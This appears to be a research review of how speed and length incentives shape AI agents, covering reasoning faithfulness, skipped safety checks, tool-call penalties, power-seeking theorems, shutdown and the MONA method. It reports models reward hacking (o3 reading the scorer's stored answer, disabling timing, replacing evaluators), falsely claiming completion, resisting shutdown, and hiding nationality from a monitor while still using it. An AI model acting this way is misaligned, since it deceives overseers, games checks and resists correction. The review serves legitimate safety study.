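Lewis-Lim and colleagues recount that earlier studies disagreed. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour. However, some of their models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese is written without the spaces that a word counter relies on. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this in simple test tasks.

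Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with ThinkPrune, the Kimi penalty and L1, and tested L1 at three target lengths, which makes 15 combinations. They measured *faithfulness* and *monitorability*. Faithfulness is how much the reasoning on one question helps an observer, here another language model, predict the answer to a similar question. If the observer is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, the reasoning has closed 12 of the 40 missing points, for a score of 30%. Monitorability is whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something added to the question changed the answer.

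Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. L1 shortened one model's reasoning by about 70%, and its score dropped from 38% to about 21%. But the Kimi penalty shortened another model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The losses arose mainly because the trained models had become less consistent, not because explanations were missing. The models gave different answers when asked the same question again, and an explanation cannot help an observer predict answers that vary at random. One task was to predict diabetes from patients' records. Before training, the model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1, its reasoning still pointed to glucose, but its answers no longer followed it reliably. It answered yes for 91% of the diabetic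 group, about half of the prediabetic group and a quarter of those with normal glucose.

When a small change in the question altered the model's answer, the reasoning became a worse explanation of that answer in 10 of the 15 cases, by 3 to 8 points.

Monitorability declined less. When the question revealed what the user wanted to hear, a monitor could detect the influence almost as well in reasoning up to 70% shorter. The exception was a set of medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. With L1's lowest target of 512 tokens, the monitorability score on these questions, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. For one model, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the hint in 40% of the responses that followed it, up from 6%. Another model more often presented the hint as agreeing with a conclusion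 reached on medical grounds.

The size of the loss depended more on how far training had compressed a model's reasoning from its usual length than on how many tokens were left. One model scored 0.49, while another whose reasoning was shorter but less compressed scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't base a safe minimum length on someone else's model.

Shortening a model's reasoning can also change behaviour unrelated to mathematics. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after their reasoning was shortened. After shortening with L1, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 58.8% of harmful requests, down from 68.8%, and completed more harmful multi-step tasks. It also improved in other languages and was better at admitting that a text didn't contain the answer to a question. On a smaller model, L1 barely affected safety but reduced the rate of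 those admissions from 51% to about 35%. Length-based training may not be the whole cause, because adding "Be concise" to the original Qwen3-8B's instructions also lowered its share of safe responses, to 63%.

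## Rewarding agents for fewer actions or less time, and what they skip

A length penalty makes a language model write less. A speed reward makes an agent that also carries parcels, edits files or searches the web do less, and some of what it stops doing may matter to people even though the reward doesn't measure it. Checking a label, asking a question, tidying up and going round a flower bed instead of through it all take extra steps, and each step lowers the return.

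### When a check earns back its steps

Suppose a check takes m steps and raises the success probability by d. With a goal bonus B and an undiscounted penalty of c per step, the check adds dB to the average return and subtracts cm. The best policy includes it only if

dB > cm

If the reward for success, B, is 1 and a 2-step check raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, the agent keeps the check as long as the per-step penalty, c, is below 0.025.

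For a discounting agent that succeeds with probability p without the check, the condition is (p + d)γ^m > p, or

d > p(γ^(−m) − 1)

In the same example, the agent keeps the check if γ is above about 0.973. Unlike the limit for the step penalty, this threshold depends on p, the chance of success without the check. At γ = 0.97, a 2-step check has to raise the success rate by 5.7 percentage points for an agent that otherwise succeeds 90% of the time, but by only 0.6 points for one that otherwise succeeds 10% of the time. With a step penalty of c = 0.03, it has to raise the rate by 6 points in both cases. On hard tasks, an agent trained with a step penalty therefore skips checks that a discounting agent would keep.

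In both formulas, d is the improvement that the reward measures. If a step only prevents harm that the reward doesn't measure, d is zero, and the agent gets more reward by skipping the step for any positive c and any γ below 1. Without a speed incentive, the reward is the same either way, so an agent that already takes the step can keep taking it.

Suppose the courier first learned its job by copying human couriers and picked up three of their habits. The designer then trains it with B = 1 and c = 0.02.

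| Habit | Steps | Effect on recorded deliveries | Other value to the owner | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling the depot before leaving | 4 | None | 0 | Dropped |
| Reading the label twice | 2 | Success rises by 0.05 | 0 | Kept |
| Moving the parcel out of the rain | 1 | None | 0.15 | Dropped |

Suppose also that each step of delay makes the owner exactly 0.02 worse off. The owner gains 0.08 because the courier no longer circles the depot. Leaving the parcel in the rain saves another 0.02 but loses 0.15. Overall, the owner is 0.05 worse off than with no penalty, even though the penalty matched the harm from each step of delay.

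Reducing c to 0.001 would not change which habits are worth keeping, but it might leave more habits in place if training is short or the designer penalises large changes to the policy. GRPO can cancel that benefit because it magnifies tiny differences in reward when every attempt succeeds. A better remedy is to measure the neglected work. If a sensor detects whether the parcel is dry and the designer adds a reward of 0.15 for a dry parcel, the courier takes the extra step and still stops circling.

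### Paying for the measurable part of a job

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees who have several tasks. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, so a bonus for scores can lead the teacher to put less effort into what the tests miss.

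In their model, an employee divides effort between activities, and the employer can base bonuses only on what someone measures. If the activities compete for the employee's effort, a larger bonus for one reduces the effort that goes into the others. The employer can't reward unmeasured work directly, but can get more of it by reducing the bonus for measured work. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. The courier's owner is in the employer's position until someone installs the sensor.

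This argument for weak incentives assumes that employees will do some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it. Many do, because they take pride in the job or would be bored doing nothing. A robot that learns from scratch, using only reward, has no habit of sheltering parcels, and removing the step penalty won't give it one. A language model has already learned from a lot of human writing, and usually from demonstrations of careful work, so it starts with habits that a speed reward can destroy. Holmström and Milgrom's conclusion therefore seems more relevant to language models than to the maze robot. They also favoured weak incentives because employees dislike the risk of being paid according to an unreliable measure, but that doesn't apply to an agent trained to maximise its average return.

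The conclusion reverses when care in one activity reduces the effort another takes, because a bonus for the measured activity then encourages both. Suppose a courier that goes to a wrong address needs 20 extra steps to go back, and rereading the label prevents this on 15% of trips. The 2-step check then saves 3 steps on average, so a step penalty is enough to make the courier check. This only works if the designer lets the episode continue until the agent has repaired its own mistakes. If the episode ends when the courier records a delivery at the wrong door, somebody else makes the second trip and the courier isn't penalized for those steps.

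Holmström and Milgrom also considered putting the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another. Similarly, a designer can give the checking to a second agent that has no step penalty.

### A box in the way

The simplest demonstration is in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test tasks on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. In several of them, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, "to encourage finishing the episode sooner rather than later". The tasks have no discounting, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Each task also has a performance function, a second score, hidden from the agent, that represents what the designers actually want.

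In the side-effects task, a box stands between the agent and the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The short route pushes the box down into a place where nobody can retrieve it, while a longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent could still move it back. The reward does not depend on where the box ends up, but the performance function subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a continuous wall.

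The researchers trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to earn a high reward without regard to whether the box could be put back.

If the longer route takes two extra steps, it lowers the agent's return by 2 and avoids a hidden penalty of 10. The designers would have accepted a detour of up to ten steps, but the agent has no reason to take even one. Removing the step penalty alone would not have changed this, because both algorithms also used a discount factor of 0.99 to keep learning stable, and discounting favors the shorter route too. Without either incentive, the two routes would have tied at 50, and the agent would have spared the box only by chance. Because the reward omits the harm, the incentive to finish quickly makes the agent prefer the harmful route.

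In a second task, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. A shortcut crosses a square where the agent loses 30 points if the supervisor is present. The trained agents took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. If they had been unable to tell, they would have lost 15 points on average by crossing, and a detour of up to 14 extra steps would have given a higher return. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason.

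They also explain why more training doesn't solve the problem. An agent has an incentive to correct mistakes that lower its reward, but not to correct a faulty reward. If the agent stops reading the label twice by mistake, further training can restore that habit, but it won't restore sheltering the parcel.

Later researchers added a penalty for side effects in general, so that the designer doesn't have to list every vase and box. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making situations unreachable that it could have reached if it had done nothing. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalising changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other, arbitrary goals. Agents using either method avoid trapping the box, and in 2020 Turner's group reduced side effects in a larger simulated world while the agent still did its job. But the designer still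 has to choose how much weight to give the penalty, and if the weight is too small compared with the time the damage would save, the agent does the damage anyway.

### Charging language models for tool calls

A language model agent can search the web or run code, and each tool call takes time and money. Models trained only for correct answers often call tools they don't need. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) show such a model running Python for elementary arithmetic. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a main way to teach models to balance success against the resources they use.

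The method that later work most often cites comes from Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*. A correct answer earns a reward that shrinks with the number of tool calls, and a wrong answer earns nothing. In one version, the reward for a correct answer after m searches is

cos(πm/(2m + 4))

where 4 is the largest number of searches allowed. The reward is 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A second version, for GRPO, compares the number of calls with the smallest number that has produced a correct answer to the same question so far. Using twice that number earns 0.87.

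The researchers multiply the correctness reward by this factor because, when they added the two, the model learned to collect reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Multiplying works like a discount, while adding works like a step penalty. Suppose a model can answer a hard question 10% of the time if it searches once. With multiplication, it gains by searching if it would otherwise be right less than 8.7% of the time. With addition, the search lowers the reward by 0.13 whether or not the answer is right, so the model would gain only if searching raised its chance of success by more than 13 points, which is impossible when that chance is only 10% with a search.

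The table compares some of the results with those of models trained on correctness alone. The first four rows cover factual questions answered with a search tool, and the last two cover competition mathematics done with a code tool. PPO is an older training algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group.

| Model, algorithm and test | Accuracy, no tool penalty | Accuracy, tool penalty | Calls, no tool penalty | Calls, tool penalty |
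|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO, NQ | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, GRPO, NQ | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7B, PPO, NQ | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7B, PPO, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 7B, GRPO, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The larger model cut its searches by 68% on NQ with almost no loss, so most of those searches had not been helping it answer the questions. The smaller model lost nearly 5 points in the first row, but this may not be a failure of training. If we treat every question as using the average number of searches, the old policy earns about 0.300 per question under the new reward, while the new, less accurate policy earns slightly more, about 0.307.

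In the search experiments, the researchers also instructed the model to search only when necessary, so the penalty may not be the only reason it searched less. They did not change the instructions in the mathematics experiments, and calls still fell by about two thirds. The drop in score on AIME 2025 amounts to one question out of 30.

Wang and colleagues recommend judging agents by "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. An agent can raise this score by making fewer calls, even if it gets more questions wrong. An agent that gets 45% of questions right with one call per question scores 0.45, while an agent that gets 20% right with one call per ten questions scores 2.

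### Penalties that depend on need

A uniform penalty discourages tool calls on hard questions as much as on easy ones. Chen and colleagues make the penalty depend on how often the model succeeds. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools. Let e be the share of attempts that fail, and k the number of calls beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. For an attempt that uses tools, the reward is multiplied by

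e + (1 − e) × e₀^(−k)

where e₀ ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. Attempts without tools lose nothing. If 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, one unnecessary call reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.45. If only two succeed, the same call reduces it to 0.92.

On nine tests, this method used 18% to 25% fewer calls than plain GRPO, and average scores rose by 7% to 10% in relative terms. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the entire reduction came from factual questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics problems, calls stayed at about one per problem.

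The method also gives extra training weight to some tokens, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A second experiment, which removed one part of the method at a time, is more informative.

| Version | HotpotQA score | HotpotQA calls | MATH accuracy | MATH calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.1 | 1.99 | 90.0% | 1.03 |
| Without the tool penalty | 51.2 | 3.49 | 87.6% | 1.06 |
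| Without the token weights | 51.4 | 1.48 | 86.6% | 0.99 |

With everything else unchanged, adding the penalty cut calls on HotpotQA by 43% and improved the score. This is good evidence that a speed incentive can remove wasted actions without harming accuracy, at least when the designer weakens it for hard questions. Too large a penalty still lowered accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the model exploring too little.

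*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with models that use tools to inspect images. Raising the weight on tool efficiency from 0.10 to 0.15 improved or preserved the score on all five reported tests, but raising it to 0.20 lowered all five. On one test, V*Bench, the score fell from 91.1 to 87.4, slightly below the 88.7 of ordinary GRPO without the penalty.

Other designers penalise tool calls only above a certain number. *ToolVision* (2026) measures beforehand which questions a model answers correctly with and without tools, rewards successful tool use on questions where tools help, and penalises calls above a threshold. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives an agent an allowance of calls based on a known good solution and reduces its reward in proportion to any excess. When the right response is to call no tool, the agent receives a reward of 1 for making no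 call and 0 otherwise.

A drop in tool calls after training does not prove that a penalty caused it. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model's tool calls fell from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12, and the paper describes the penalty on superfluous calls as implicit. One possible cause is that early attempts to use tools often fail. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* reports that under standard training, models tried tools in only about 30% of attempts, and that on about 40% of questions every attempt with a tool was wrong. GRPO then makes tool use less likely even without a penalty on calls.

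These tests score only the answer. A search that confirms the answer the model would have given anyway doesn't change the score, so a penalty trains the model to skip it. But that search is useful to a person who wants to know where a fact came from or whether it has changed since the model was trained.

### Paying for work in parallel

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes a model trained to save time by dividing up its work. A main agent, the orchestrator, can create subagents and give each a part of the task. The report gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Training updates only the orchestrator, not the subagents.

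Its reward has three parts: one for the quality of the result, one for creating subagents and one for the share of subtasks they finish. The second part was added because an orchestrator in training tends to end up doing everything itself. But rewarding the creation of subagents allows a new form of gaming that the report calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The third part is meant to prevent this, though an orchestrator could still get that reward by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces both extra rewards to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the result is rewarded.

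The lasting pressure towards speed comes from a limit on *critical steps*. A stage's critical steps are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of whichever parallel subagent takes the most. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage has 31 critical steps and 53 steps in total. Splitting the 30-step job into two parallel halves of 15 reduces the critical steps to 16 without changing the total. Adding five useless 10-step subagents to the original three raises the total to 103 but leaves the critical steps at 31.

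On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the group of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its best score was 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the group scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the reward, because they compare many agents with one. *Kimi K2.5* also attributes the better scores to each subagent working with a short, separate record of its own task.

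The same report describes a token budget that is switched on and off during training and applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. The budget cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on test scores. Among other things, the model did much less repeated verification. That is probably a good tradeoff for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but the scores don't show whether it would be for an agent about to delete files.

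### How the unit changes the shortcut

A designer who wants to save time has to count something, and an agent can often lower the count without saving any time.

| What the designer counts | How an agent can lower the count | What may grow instead |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Put ten tool calls into one turn | Calls per turn |
| Tool calls | Write one long script, or reason without tools | Code per call, or text |
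| Tokens the agent writes | Leave more work to tools and subagents | Tool and subagent use |
| The main agent's steps | Delegate | Subagents' steps |
| Critical steps or minutes | Run more subagents at once | Total computing |
| A program's measured running time | Look up the answer or interfere with the timer | Errors in the measurement |

Bundling actions into fewer turns can remove checks even if the number of actions stays the same. Suppose a coding agent has to make ten changes to a program, with a penalty of 0.02 per turn. If it tests the program after each change, it takes 20 turns and the penalty totals 0.40. If it makes all ten changes in one turn and tests once, the penalty is 0.04. With a bonus of 1 for success, bundling gives a higher expected return as long as it lowers the probability of success by less than 36 percentage points. The agent also can't find out that the first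 change fails before making the second, and a person who approves each turn has to review all ten changes at once.

*Synthesize and Reward* counts calls instead of steps, so a turn with three calls uses three calls of the budget. The stated reason is fairness, since a model that correctly makes three calls at once should not lose reward for it. The rule also means that a model can't save budget by bundling calls into one turn.

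Two of the studies above checked whether models respond to a tool penalty by moving work from tools into text, and both found the opposite. Wang and colleagues report shorter responses as well as fewer calls, and Chen and colleagues report fewer tokens than with plain GRPO. On the questions tested, the unnecessary calls had apparently come with unnecessary text. The evidence of evasion is firmer when the penalized unit is easy to avoid, as with the models that reasoned in Chinese when researchers penalized them for each word.

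### Reporting unfinished work as done

An agent can also save steps by declaring the job finished early. Suppose k steps of work remain, finished work always passes the final check, and unfinished work passes with probability q. A penalised agent does better by stopping now if

ck > (1 − q)B

Suppose an agent gets a reward of B = 1 for passing a check, loses c = 0.01 per step, and has 30 steps of work left. It gains by stopping early if q, the probability that the check misses unfinished work, is above 70%. If the reward is instead discounted by γ = 0.99 per step, it gains if q is above 0.99^30, or about 74%. A stricter check lowers q, which allows a larger speed incentive without giving the agent a reason to stop early.

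Agents can have a reason to falsely claim completion even without a speed incentive, though. With no discount and no per-step penalty, an agent that can't finish the task still earns 0 for admitting this and qB on average for claiming success. If a language model falsely reports that all tests pass, the report is equally consistent with a speed reward in training and with a checker that was easy to fool. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare two models whose training differs only in the speed term.

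The image-drawing model described earlier, in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, comes fairly close to showing that agents skip work when rewarded for finishing sooner. Its accuracy fell slightly when its designers made stopping more attractive, but they changed two parts of the reward at once, so the cause is unclear. The tool-call experiments provide little evidence because their tasks need only a short factual answer, which leaves hardly any work to skip.

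An agent that skips tests may also be following a user's request to hurry, such as "I need this in five minutes", whatever its training reward was. Instructions can also have side effects. For example, telling Qwen3-8B to "Be concise" lowered its share of safe responses without any further training.

### When the score is the running time

Some tasks ask an agent to make a program run fast and use the program's running time as the score. This rewards the program's speed rather than the agent's, but a similar problem arises because the agent may be able to change the measurement that determines the score.

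METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, describes several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The model's program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the routine appeared to take almost no time. In another case, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with.

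METR counted such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and found it more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. The model could usually recognise the problem when asked. After o3 planned the first of these tricks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

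Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried different instructions, with 20 runs for each, on a task that involves speeding up a program for training language models. The cheating continued in most runs when o3 was told to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* identifies this kind of task as the easiest to exploit.

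Newer models have done similar things on more realistic work. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading models exploited the evaluation system on GSO, a set of tasks that require making existing software faster. These were ordinary difficult problems that researchers had not made impossible.

This evidence doesn't show that rewarding speed taught the models to cheat. The models received no reward during METR's tests, and METR infers that they had learned in training, from rewards that outsiders haven't seen, that such tricks earn reward. o3 also cheated on a programming-contest task where speed wasn't scored, replacing the evaluator with one that always gave a perfect score. METR suggests that RE-Bench had so many cases of cheating partly because the model could read the whole scoring function, which would make any score easier to fake, whether it measured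 time or correct answers.

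## How time preference bears on power-seeking, interruption and shutdown

Tools, money and computing power help an agent finish sooner, but acquiring them takes time. An agent that cares only about the near future might therefore not acquire them. Whether impatience makes an agent safer depends on how the designer made it impatient.

### When better tools are worth the delay

Suppose the courier has an endless queue of parcels, each with a bonus of 1 and each taking 10 steps to deliver. Before starting, it can spend 50 steps acquiring better tools, which cut every later delivery to 5 steps. The discounted returns are

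- without the tools: γ^10 + γ^20 + γ^30 + ⋯ = γ^10/(1−γ^10)
- with the tools: γ^55 + γ^60 + γ^65 + ⋯ = γ^55/(1−γ^5)

At γ = 0.9, the courier gets 0.54 without the tools and 0.007 with them, so it starts delivering at once. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 9.5 and 11.7, so it invests in the tools first. Its choice switches at a γ of about 0.985.

With a step penalty and no discounting, the courier invests in the tools when more than 10 parcels remain, because n parcels take 10n steps without the tools and 50 + 5n with them. The size of the penalty makes no difference. With neither a penalty nor discounting, the courier would have no reason to prefer either plan, so its reason to invest comes from the pressure to finish quickly. A courier that discounts with γ = 0.99 invests only when at least 29 parcels remain. If each episode covers a single delivery and later episodes don't count, neither courier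 invests.

An agent with a low γ won't make slow investments, but it can still make quick ones. At γ = 0.9, the courier still acquires the tools if getting them takes 9 steps or fewer. If the quickest way to get them is to take another robot's, and the reward doesn't measure that harm, a low γ won't stop the courier from taking them.

A γ low enough to discourage long-term investment also encourages the courier to risk the parcel, because it needed a γ above about 0.975 to stay off the uneven route and the stairs.

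### What the power-seeking theorems say about γ

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies what agents would do under many different reward functions. It defines the power of a state as the average, over those reward functions, of the best return available from that state, excluding the current state's reward and scaled to a reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. In this example, neither figure changes as γ varies between 0 and 1.

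"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines what agents "tend" to do by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if it is the better choice in at least as many of these reassignments as the other. The paper's results differ in how they depend on γ.

| Claim | Discount factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tend to keep more options open | Any γ from 0 to 1 | Proved, if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller |
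| Agents tend to avoid shutdown | γ = 1, treated as average reward | Proved, if the agent could settle in other states |
| Agents tend to gather resources at others' expense | γ close to 1 | Conjecture |

The second result is easier to apply than the first, which needs a symmetry that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown. Without discounting, shutdown is best only if it has the highest of the ten rewards, so the agent avoids it under nine in ten ways of assigning those rewards to the states.

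Discounting can reverse an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states. Shutdown is one step away, the other nine are 20 steps further off, and the agent earns nothing on the way. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown in 88% of cases at a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, 74% at 0.99 and 11% at 0.9.

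This calculation treats shutdown as a state in which the agent keeps receiving a reward specific to that state. In most training, an agent receives nothing after an episode ends, so whether the other rewards are positive or negative matters more than γ, as it does for early quitting. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that rewards are never negative. They consider goals that fit an agent's training but don't determine its behaviour in new situations, and find that a higher γ raises the share of these goals that lead it to avoid shutdown.

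In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to both results. He points out that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only a good position for reaching one's goals, which might be to save the whales. The claim that an agent will avoid shutdown is also much weaker than the claim that it will disempower humanity. His most effective objection varies their example. A designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it counts sheep. With 90 such states and 9 outside, the counting argument implies that the agent would choose Dreamland in 10 cases out of 11. If that seems absurd because the agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

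In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues against Krakovna and Kramár that training constrains behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one before.

These are good objections to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting reward functions. They don't apply to the courier's investment in tools, because its designer has chosen the reward function and anyone can calculate that the courier earns more reward by investing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers normally try to choose a good reward function rather than pick one at random.

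### Pauses

If an operator pauses an agent for d steps, a step penalty lowers its return by cd, while a discount multiplies the goal reward by γ^d. With B = 1, a 5-step pause on the courier's steady route lowers its return from 0.80 to 0.70 under a step penalty of c = 0.02, and from 0.60 to 0.46 under a discount of γ = 0.95. Both rewards give the courier a reason to avoid the operator, even if the pause protects someone.

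Suppose the operator stops half the couriers on the main street for 20 steps each. The average delay is 10 steps, so the penalised courier would accept a detour of up to 9 steps to avoid the street. The discounting courier would accept a detour of only up to 7, because it prefers an uncertain delay to a certain one of the same average length.

The designer can remove this incentive by applying no penalty or discount to steps during a pause. The agent then neither gains nor loses from the pause itself, but it could still gain if the world changes in the meantime. For example, a courier agent waiting at a shut gate would benefit from getting itself paused until the gate opens, because it would avoid the penalty and discount for waiting.

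Whether an agent learns to resist interruption also depends on its learning algorithm. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that, in the interruption task of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Rainbow learned to allow interruptions while A2C learned to resist them. This agreed with an earlier theoretical argument by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong that some algorithms, including Q-learning, can learn without acquiring a reason to avoid interruptions.

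### Shutdown as a loss or a relief

An agent that shuts down gives up whatever it would have earned by continuing. For example, a courier that shuts down with 10 steps to go, and gets no reward after shutdown, gives up whatever it would have earned by finishing the trip.

| Reward | Value of continuing | Effect of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1, γ = 0.95 | 0.60 | Loss |
| Bonus of 1, c = 0.02 | 0.80 | Loss |
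| Bonus of 1, c = 0.2 | −1 | Relief |
| Minimum-time task | −10 | Relief |

A discounting agent can be harder to stop than one with a per-step penalty. If shutdown is certain on the direct route, the courier with a per-step penalty of c = 0.02 will add up to 39 steps to avoid it, and beyond that the penalties exceed the bonus. The discounting courier will make a detour of any length, because even a very late bonus is worth more than nothing. Discounting limits only how much other reward it would give up to keep running.

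Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter pointed out in 2016 that an agent whose rewards are all negative until shutdown and zero afterwards will try to shut down immediately. They, and later Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, suggested making agents safer by giving them the goal of shutting down and making useful work the way to achieve it. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent might misbehave so that people switch it off, or do harm to make sure that nobody switches it on again.

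Penalizing failed endings discourages early quitting, but it gives the agent more reason to resist shutdown if the penalty also applies when the operator ends the episode. With a penalty of c/(1−γ), shutdown is as bad for the agent as never arriving. Armstrong's alternative, utility indifference, credits the agent at shutdown with what it would have expected from continuing. A courier that expects 0.80 from continuing receives 0.80 at shutdown, so it gains nothing by resisting. Thornley and colleagues object, among other things, that the courier also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

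Language models sometimes resist shutdown in order to finish a task. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also told three leading models how to comply, the resistance disappeared.

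Thorstad attributes Schlatter and colleagues' results largely to a problem with one model and to unclear instructions, which fits how quickly the resistance to shutdown fell. The experiment doesn't compare models trained with and without a speed reward, so it can't show whether such a reward adds to the resistance.

### Myopic agents

Impatience is most extreme at γ = 0, when the agent considers only the reward for its next action. Researchers call such an agent *myopic*. It has no reason to spend 50 steps getting tools, or to disable a camera now so that it can cheat later.

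An agent that values only its immediate reward has no reason to start a 10-step delivery, because the bonus comes only on the last step. A step penalty doesn't help, since it subtracts the same amount from every action. Someone has to reward each useful step as it happens, as in Knox and Stone's experiments with human trainers.

How much myopia restricts an agent depends on what counts as a step. An agent can't do much in one step if a step is a single movement of a robot's arm, but if a step is a whole message from a language model, it can contain a complete plan and the program to carry it out.

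Myopic training does not guarantee a myopic model either. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model may also have acquired long-term habits or goals earlier in its training. A later stage with γ = 0 gives it no new reason to plan ahead, but may not remove those habits or goals.

### MONA, or leaving the foresight to the overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, proposes a way to keep a myopic agent useful. After each action, the agent receives the ordinary reward for that step plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Training maximises this sum one step at a time. The agent can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

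The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent sets up an undeserved reward over several steps. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the difficult cases.

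With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on good tests the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the program's score could not influence how the model wrote its tests. Its measured reward was lower and its programs were better, although both models received the same rewards for the same steps. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, and the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

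A second experiment asked the model to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The correct answer matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then used the tone to decide. Changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions of the model trained with MONA. The researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information, so the penalty probably didn't teach it to be secretive.

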